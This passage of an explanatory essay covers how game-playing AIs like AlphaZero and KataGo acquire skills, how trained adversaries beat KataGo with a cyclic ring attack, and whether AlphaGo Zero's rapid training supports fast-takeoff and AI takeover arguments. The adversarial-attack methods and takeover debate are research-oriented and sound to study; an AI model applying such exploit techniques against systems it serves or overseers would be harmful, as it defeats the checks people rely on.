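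Tian and colleagues suspect that the type of network is the cause. A convolutional network, whose layers combine only neighbouring points, may memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The mixed network recognised 80% of ladders correctly and the convolutional one 59%. The data were the same, so the network design must account for most of the difference.

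The mixed network was only slightly stronger overall, by about 50 Elo points. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while the other network won 53.6%. Nobody could have guessed from those ratings alone how much the two differed on ladders.

KataGo avoids much of the problem with ladders because its network receives ladder information as an input. Its training curve therefore can't show when self-play alone would have discovered ladders, and ELF OpenGo's ladder errors would have predicted KataGo's poorly.

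### Openings, endgames and corner sequences

Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to learn the endgame well before the opening. With a random network, the search is reliable only in the last few moves, where it can reach the end of the game and count the score. Once the network has learned those moves, it can guide the search a little earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening.

To test this, they compared the moves preferred by successive checkpoints with those of the prototype and of human professionals. Agreement on moves 1–60 lagged behind, which they traced to early overfitting from which the network recovered. Agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They attribute this to the network quickly learning the easy positions from every stage of the game and then improving on the hard ones.

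The test is not quite a fair trial of the original idea, under which the final moves should be learned earliest. Many games of Go last more than 200 moves, so the test left out their final moves. Agreement with professionals is also an imperfect measure of move quality, especially in the opening, where several moves may be equally good. ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, or 8% of the run, while its strength continued to rise.

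AlphaGo Zero's corner play also changed in ways that its rating does not show. Silver and colleagues recorded which joseki, or standard corner sequences, the program played most often in games against itself. After 10 hours of training, it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation new to them.

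The 3-3 invasion topped the list 11 hours after the program had passed AlphaGo Lee, so the program's basic corner play was still changing at that strength. However, the dates show only when each sequence was popular. In self-play the same network chooses both sides' moves, so a sequence can disappear because the network has found a better reply to it or because it has found a slightly better alternative.

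### When chess concepts became readable

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and looked for human chess concepts inside the network at checkpoints along the way. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and 116 narrower ones, such as whether a player has both bishops.

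For each concept, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that tries to calculate the concept's value from the activations of one layer, the numbers that the layer passes on to the next. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and, for concepts with a numerical value, scored it on 30,000 others with

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

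Here *c*ₘ is the concept's true value in position *m*, *ĉ*ₘ is the probe's estimate, and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on only a few of each layer's 16,384 activations, so it could compute little of the concept itself. The positions were the same at every checkpoint, so a rise in the score had to come from a change in the network.

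The group also fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from the concepts, to see how much each concept counted at each stage of training.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned most of what it would learn about the value of the pieces |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts became easier to read; king safety, threats and mobility began to influence the evaluation |
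| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings replaced nearly random first moves |
| 64,000 | Probes could read Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | That score stopped becoming easier to read; piece values settled close to those in chess books |

Some of these changes were abrupt. AlphaZero adopted the king's pawn opening, 1.e4, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability the network gave to the four most common human replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

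Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, assessed the same period before seeing the other results, using 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. In his view, the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely and the 32,000-step version evaluated it soundly. He thought the program handled king safety better by 64,000 steps, and by 128,000 could judge much more reliably which attacks would work.

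Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the group had successive checkpoints play each other in 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. This is weak evidence for Kramnik's view because the differences are small and the quiet openings produced more draws, which by themselves shrink a rating gap.

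A forecaster could not have used these concepts to predict when AlphaZero would pass Stockfish. AlphaZero did so at 300,000 steps in DeepMind's published run, but in the run that was probed, how well the probe could read Stockfish's own score from the network had levelled off by 128,000 steps. The two runs had different learning-rate schedules, so their step counts don't match exactly, but the gap is large. The probe did not detect whatever took AlphaZero past Stockfish in the later steps.

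The concepts appeared at very similar times in a second run by McGrath and colleagues, but they warn that the timing depends on the training settings. For example, the program that generated the games received a new network every 1,000 steps, and a different interval would have shifted the period in which openings appeared.

The choice of moves varied more from run to run. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a bishop on the third move, Black has two main replies of about equal merit. Two of four training runs put about 90% of the probability on a knight move, the Berlin Defence, and the other two put nearly as much on the traditional pawn move. A researcher could therefore use one run to predict roughly when the next would learn openings, but not which reply it would settle on.

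Human history would have been a poor guide as well. Nearly all of the earliest recorded games begin with 1.e4, and players broadened their choice of first moves over the next five centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and then narrowed its choice.

A successful probe shows only that information about a concept is present in a simple form. The network may not use that information, or may have learned something else that usually goes with the concept. The information may also be present when a probe fails, but in a form too complicated for the probe to read. No particular *r*² marks the point at which a network has acquired a concept, so any single date for acquiring it depends partly on the threshold chosen.

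Recent successors mostly study finished networks instead of following one through training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compared the layers of a chess network. Between layers 6 and 10, playing strength levelled off and most concept preferences stayed fairly constant, but the preferred moves became less aggressive and more protective of the king. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which also studies a trained network, points out that in McGrath and colleagues' results the bishop pair was clearest only very late in training, so not every concept developed early.

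### A weakness that amateurs can see

The clearest case of a flaw hidden by a high rating is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against fixed copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early KataGo checkpoints playing without search, then against stronger checkpoints, and then against KataGo with more search.

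The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

In the second, more serious attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a closed ring of stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

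This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million simulations a move, KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50, although the adversary used only 600. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, and Elo ratings can't represent a circle like this.

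Humans can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the Chinese program FineArt.

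The weakness did not shrink steadily as KataGo improved. When KataGo played without search, the finished cyclic adversary did well against the newest checkpoint and one from about a quarter of the way through training, but badly against an even earlier, weaker one. A different version of the adversary exploited other weaknesses in that early checkpoint.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's public run started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

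In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued the cycle of attack and repair and tried two other defences. The table shows how each repaired program did against an adversary trained to beat it.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
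| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network also had a new weakness. It repeatedly gave away two stones in a situation where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move, though it did worse against deeper search. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic attack to the training games. The May 2024 network still lost to another cyclic adversary, which used a larger ring.

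In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but not new ones. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations a move. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. To a human, all these attacks differ only slightly. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of the newer ones, which still rely on capturing a ring, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the work.

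KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution was to blame for the weakness to cyclic attacks, since a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from its own self-play, with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. It reached about the level of top humans at 32,768 simulations a move, but cyclic attacks beat it as well. They now suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot is unlikely to discover it.

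Ju and colleagues had more success with their mixed network. On positions from 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they tested it only on an existing attack, which is easier to defend against than a new one. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack took little compute. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a complete defence.

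The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how vulnerable the 2026 networks are. KataGo recently moved to transformers but may still have the flaw, since the transformer program was vulnerable too.

### From the rating to a single skill

These cases suggest why someone could forecast a rating correctly and still be wrong about a particular skill:

1. A rating depends only on the results of games.
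2. The opponents help to determine which positions arise in those games.
3. A skill therefore affects the rating only to the extent that opponents bring about positions that require it.
4. In self-play the opponents are close relatives of the program, and they rarely exploit a weakness that they share.
5. The rating can therefore rise smoothly while a skill is missing or a flaw persists.

A simple formula shows how small the effect can be. Let *q* be the share of games in which an opponent brings about the difficult position. The program's expected score is then

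$$S = (1-q)\,S_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,S_{\text{difficult}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program scores 60% in ordinary games and 5% in games with the difficult position. If the position arises in one game in a thousand against one opponent, the flaw lowers the program's rating by about 0.4 Elo points, far too little to see on any training curve. If a second opponent can force the position in 95% of games, the program scores about 8% against it. The program is then about 70 points stronger than the first opponent and 430 points weaker than the second, although it scores 60% against both in ordinary games.

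A network's rating can depend heavily on the positions used to measure it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a network that plays without search at a rating of 2,750 in standard chess, but close to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Because that network learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play, it is not evidence about shared weaknesses. KataGo is better evidence for those. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its flaws before they did.

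Some skills could still have been predicted. McGrath and colleagues found similar timing in two runs, so measuring a concept in one run could have supported a reasonable forecast for the next. ELF OpenGo's ladder errors at least showed a pattern around the cuts in the learning rate. Both forecasts would need a test of the skill itself, and nobody could have written a test for cyclic positions before knowing they were a problem.

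A defender of the rating could reply that average strength decides ordinary matches. ELF OpenGo's games against the four Korean professionals support this. In some games, the program's estimated chance of winning fell suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained real advantages from those mistakes but could not keep them, and the program won all 20 games. Its overall strength predicted that result far better than its record on ladders did.

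The reply holds against opponents who play ordinary good Go, but not against one who has studied the program and can steer most games towards its weakness. Even an accurate forecast of KataGo's rating would not have shown that a human could give it a nine-stone handicap and win.

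## Whether fast training is evidence of sudden capability

AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run is good evidence that once a method works, it can pass human level quickly on enough chips. It is much weaker evidence that AI capabilities will arrive suddenly, because the three days don't include the years of research that came before. People have cited the run as a sign of sudden progress since the month the paper appeared.

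### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a debate about how AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a "foom", in which one AI system improves itself over weeks or hours until it is far more intelligent than anything else. Hanson expected many systems to improve together as parts of a growing economy. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published in October 2017.

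AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, yet it became stronger than the versions that had. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Hanson had also expected AI for any one field to need specialised parts from many companies, so that no single laboratory could get far ahead, but DeepMind got far ahead with one network and a search algorithm. In two years, computers went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. They made these gains without an AI improving its own design, the basis of most of Yudkowsky's case for a foom.

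Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. He also admitted that he lost money betting against AlphaGo, which had progressed faster than even he expected.

Hanson answered that the debate had been about how fast one system could grow relative to the whole world, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to computer science's many simple, general tools that do a specific job better than any person, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is the main difficulty. One more tool is therefore little evidence that a few of them could ever do most of the world's work.

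A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool, because it replaced a complicated program with a simpler one that played better. This is a fair point against Hanson, whose argument depends on strong systems needing to be complex. Another reader suggested that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky, but that AlphaGo Zero is only one data point.

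### Three speeds

Yudkowsky's post cites both three days and two years as signs of rapid progress, but these figures measure different things. The figure for the whole field is much longer.

| What improves | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network during a training run | Random play | AlphaGo Lee's level | 36 hours |
| One laboratory's programs, from version to version | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Zero | 2 years |
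| The best program anywhere | Human beginner | Above the best humans | More than 30 years |

The last figure comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and Grace counts them as better than the best humans from 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The 1987 date is rough because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

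A training curve measures only how much one network improves during a run. Each AlphaGo Zero run started from random play, so its curve doesn't show any of the research that produced the method. With a tenth of the chips, the 36 hours of training would have become about 15 days, but the field's 30 years of research would hardly have changed.

The speed of a single run does matter to the worry that a laboratory could start training a harmless system one week and have a dangerous one the next. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for such a rapid change, at least in a board game. Yudkowsky's claim that one laboratory can leave the rest of the world behind depends on the other two speeds.

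### Fast by which measure?

AlphaGo Zero's rise was clearly fast when measured in hours, which are the right unit for anyone who would have to react before a training run ends. But the hours a run takes depend on the number of chips.

Measured by the number of games it played, AlphaGo Zero learned slowly. A professional who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games. AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million, roughly 27 times as many, by the time it passed AlphaGo Lee. The comparison is a little unfair, because the professional also learns from teachers and books. Yudkowsky's comparison with centuries of human play holds up better, because humanity as a whole has played far more than 2.5 million games.

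Whether the field's progress was sudden depends on where the human range begins. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's estimate, made similar estimates for other tasks in 2020. The StarCraft figure comes from its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
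| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Go programs spent most of the 30 years at levels a keen amateur can reach. In 2011 the program Zen was already a strong amateur, at 5 dan, and programs took about five more years to beat Lee Sedol. Measured from professional level instead, the rise took 15 months, from the win over Fan Hui in October 2015 to AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record in January 2017.

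### What people expected

Nobody outside DeepMind saw any part of AlphaGo Zero's training curve before the paper came out, so outsiders' surprise at the result can't have come from extrapolating the curve wrongly. Most of the written forecasts are about when a program would beat the best humans.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, from the trend in Go programs | Superhuman play in 4 years |
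| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, from a gain of about one dan a year | Programs might beat the world champion in about 10 years |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI | Superhuman play in at most 5 years |
| March 2016, just before the match | Users of two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus | AlphaGo has a 65% or 64% chance of beating Lee Sedol |

Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend in the strength of Go programs, but Yamashita's predicted date was about a year too early and Bostrom's about eight years too late. Progress had slowed between the two forecasts, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date in 2014. The trend was evidently too irregular to give a precise date, but it did not rule out an early one.

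Expectations changed quickly after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play was within reach. By October 2017, superhuman Go programs already existed. AlphaGo Zero was new because it reached that level without human games and in three days.

There are fewer recorded guesses about how long learning from scratch would take. In the March 2016 discussion thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a commenter who linked to an interview with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, guessed "a few months or so". Another commentator assumed that training on human games took about a month, and so guessed three months to several years. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

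The second guess overestimated the number of days by a factor of at least 90, but the number of chips could account for that. If AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 TPUs, the same training on 18 of them would have taken three months.

DeepMind's researchers were surprised too. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero "surprisingly" outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and noted that AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. They did not publish an earlier estimate, so it is unclear how far the result exceeded their expectations.

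Memories of surprise are less reliable than written forecasts. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Readers pointed out that the two public sites had put it at about 65%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could forecast on those sites, while the 20% had come from superforecasters.

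### How far ahead of the trend?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to improve gradually. When he debated this with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he said Yudkowsky was significantly overestimating how far AlphaZero had broken the trend. Yudkowsky held that AlphaGo had broken the trend in Go with little new technology, and that small technical steps can therefore produce large jumps in ability.

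A week later, in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher who forecasts AI progress), Christiano estimated the size of the break. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is the difference in strength that one handicap stone makes up between amateurs. Christiano converted this to about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. (Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the graph he cited comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

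At least two of the 11 years came from faster hardware during play, and self-play ratings exaggerate the lead. During the discussion, Christiano raised his estimate of the lead from five or six years to between seven and nine, and ended with a best guess of ten.

Reaching human level departed less from the earlier trend than the later gains beyond it did. By Christiano's figures, the 2012 system was rated about 1,985 on DeepMind's scale. At 200 points a year, programs would have reached the top human's rating of roughly 3,600 in about 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

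The same rate can be applied to each new version, using the ratings from DeepMind's final tournament.

| Step | Elo gain | Years at the old rate | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2012 to AlphaGo Fan | About 1,160 | 5.8 | About 3 |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

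From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's programs improved about seven times as fast as the earlier trend. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim of rapid progress, and it comes from comparing successive programs, not from a training curve. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch, made the smallest advance of the four AlphaGo versions.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, because in hindsight one can always search for a measure that makes progress look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The conversion to Elo also answers part of the objection, since Yudkowsky had called Elo the obvious measure. Yudkowsky also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap.

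AI Impacts has compared jumps like this across the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress on some measure. AI Impacts found at least one substantial jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). That share is weak evidence of how common such jumps are in technology generally, because the group mostly chose cases that already looked discontinuous.

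AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years' progress, and *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) links it to better hardware. The chess study used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which could not test AlphaZero because DeepMind never released it.

None of the four steps in Go reaches ten years either, although together they put Go about ten years ahead. All these figures include gains from hardware. A better test would exclude those gains, and according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts listed Go ratings adjusted for hardware as a particularly important case to check.

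### Method or money

Yudkowsky's case is strongest on the program's design. AlphaGo Zero started without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm but started with them. Spending alone can't explain why AlphaGo Zero didn't need human knowledge.

The finished AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs in matches, but generating its training games probably took more than a thousand. Yudkowsky's post mentions the four TPUs, which makes it sound as though the achievement took little computing power.

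Hardware also distorts the comparison with earlier programs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warns that its records mix very different machines. At one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui less than a year later. Before AlphaGo Zero appeared, *Performance Trends in AI* noted that the ratings of both AlphaGo and chess programs rise roughly in a straight line as hardware grows exponentially. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and that computing power explained about three of them.

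Very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and Christiano considers this the main reason such fast progress was possible. At a gathering about a year before the Fan Hui result, experts on game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

By 2021, Yudkowsky gave spending a larger role. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he described "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" as a way to get powerful capabilities without self-improvement. He still counted this against Hanson, whose arguments had implied that AI would not scale so quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions, rates Hanson's as more accurate on this question because computing power has driven so much of the progress since 2012. It also credits Hanson with expecting improvements to spread easily from one AI project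 to another.

The open replications support Hanson on that second point. Yudkowsky had suggested that if others could not build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. Within seven months of the paper, Leela Zero's volunteers and Facebook had programs that beat professionals. DeepMind's expertise therefore gave it only a short lead once it had published the method, though it could have kept the method secret for longer.

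In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says his view of intelligence could change if big, lumpy innovations greatly improved a system. KataGo's reduction in compute was large but not lumpy, because it came from several modest improvements. The step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master is a better candidate for a lumpy innovation, since it added more than 1,100 Elo points in ten months.

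### Closed games and crowded industries

A Go program can test strategies quickly and exactly because the rules supply a perfect simulator, every game has a clear winner, and thousands of games can run at once. In a field where each trial takes a day in a laboratory, 2.5 million trials would keep 1,000 laboratories busy for almost seven years, so the progress of a method that learned as much from each trial as AlphaGo Zero did would not look sudden.

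Yudkowsky answers that people also had the complete rules of Go and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. So anyone who expects the real world to slow AI down must assume that the world contains facts an AI can't learn quickly, even though people learn them from one another. This is a reasonable point, but AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about how fast an AI could learn such facts, because it never had to learn any.

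Christiano objects on economic grounds. He argues that most technologies start as weak prototypes and improve gradually as more people work on them and more money is invested. Big jumps are most likely in neglected fields, and fields that are worth a lot of money rarely stay neglected. Go was a neglected field before 2015, but AI that could transform the economy would come from a crowded industry, in which competitors would already have built something nearly as good.

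In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky applied this rule to EfficientZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first thought it might refute Christiano's view. By one estimate, the best earlier program of the same family would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Christiano guessed that the gains in the two previous years had been about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not shocking, especially on a problem with few researchers and almost no commercial value.

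Yudkowsky replied that the line of research that leads to human-level AI could be just as neglected until shortly before it succeeds. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. In the September discussion, he had also accepted that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast. The two therefore disagree more about whether the decisive field will resemble Go in 2015 or a large industry than about what happened in Go.

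### The argument in recent use

MIRI's *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the institute's case that smarter-than-human AI would be catastrophic, still cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. It argues that AI spends little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. It says Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. That is accurate for matches, but it covers only the top of the human range, and the three days were the length of one training run using a method that DeepMind had spent years developing.

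The version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem*, makes the stronger claim that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A critic there called this false for Go, chess and several other tasks. The critic wrote that it becomes mostly true for Go only if "doing" the task means beating one of the top 1,000 professionals.

A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated and suggested that humans usually stop being competitive "within just a handful of years", which fits the history of Go better. The critic thought this milder wording changed the argument, because if AI stays near human level for several years, people can study it and use it for safety research before anything much stronger exists. The critic estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another participant replied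 that even slow progress must eventually pass from systems too weak to do serious harm to systems strong enough to do it, and that safety methods tested on the weaker systems might fail on the stronger ones.
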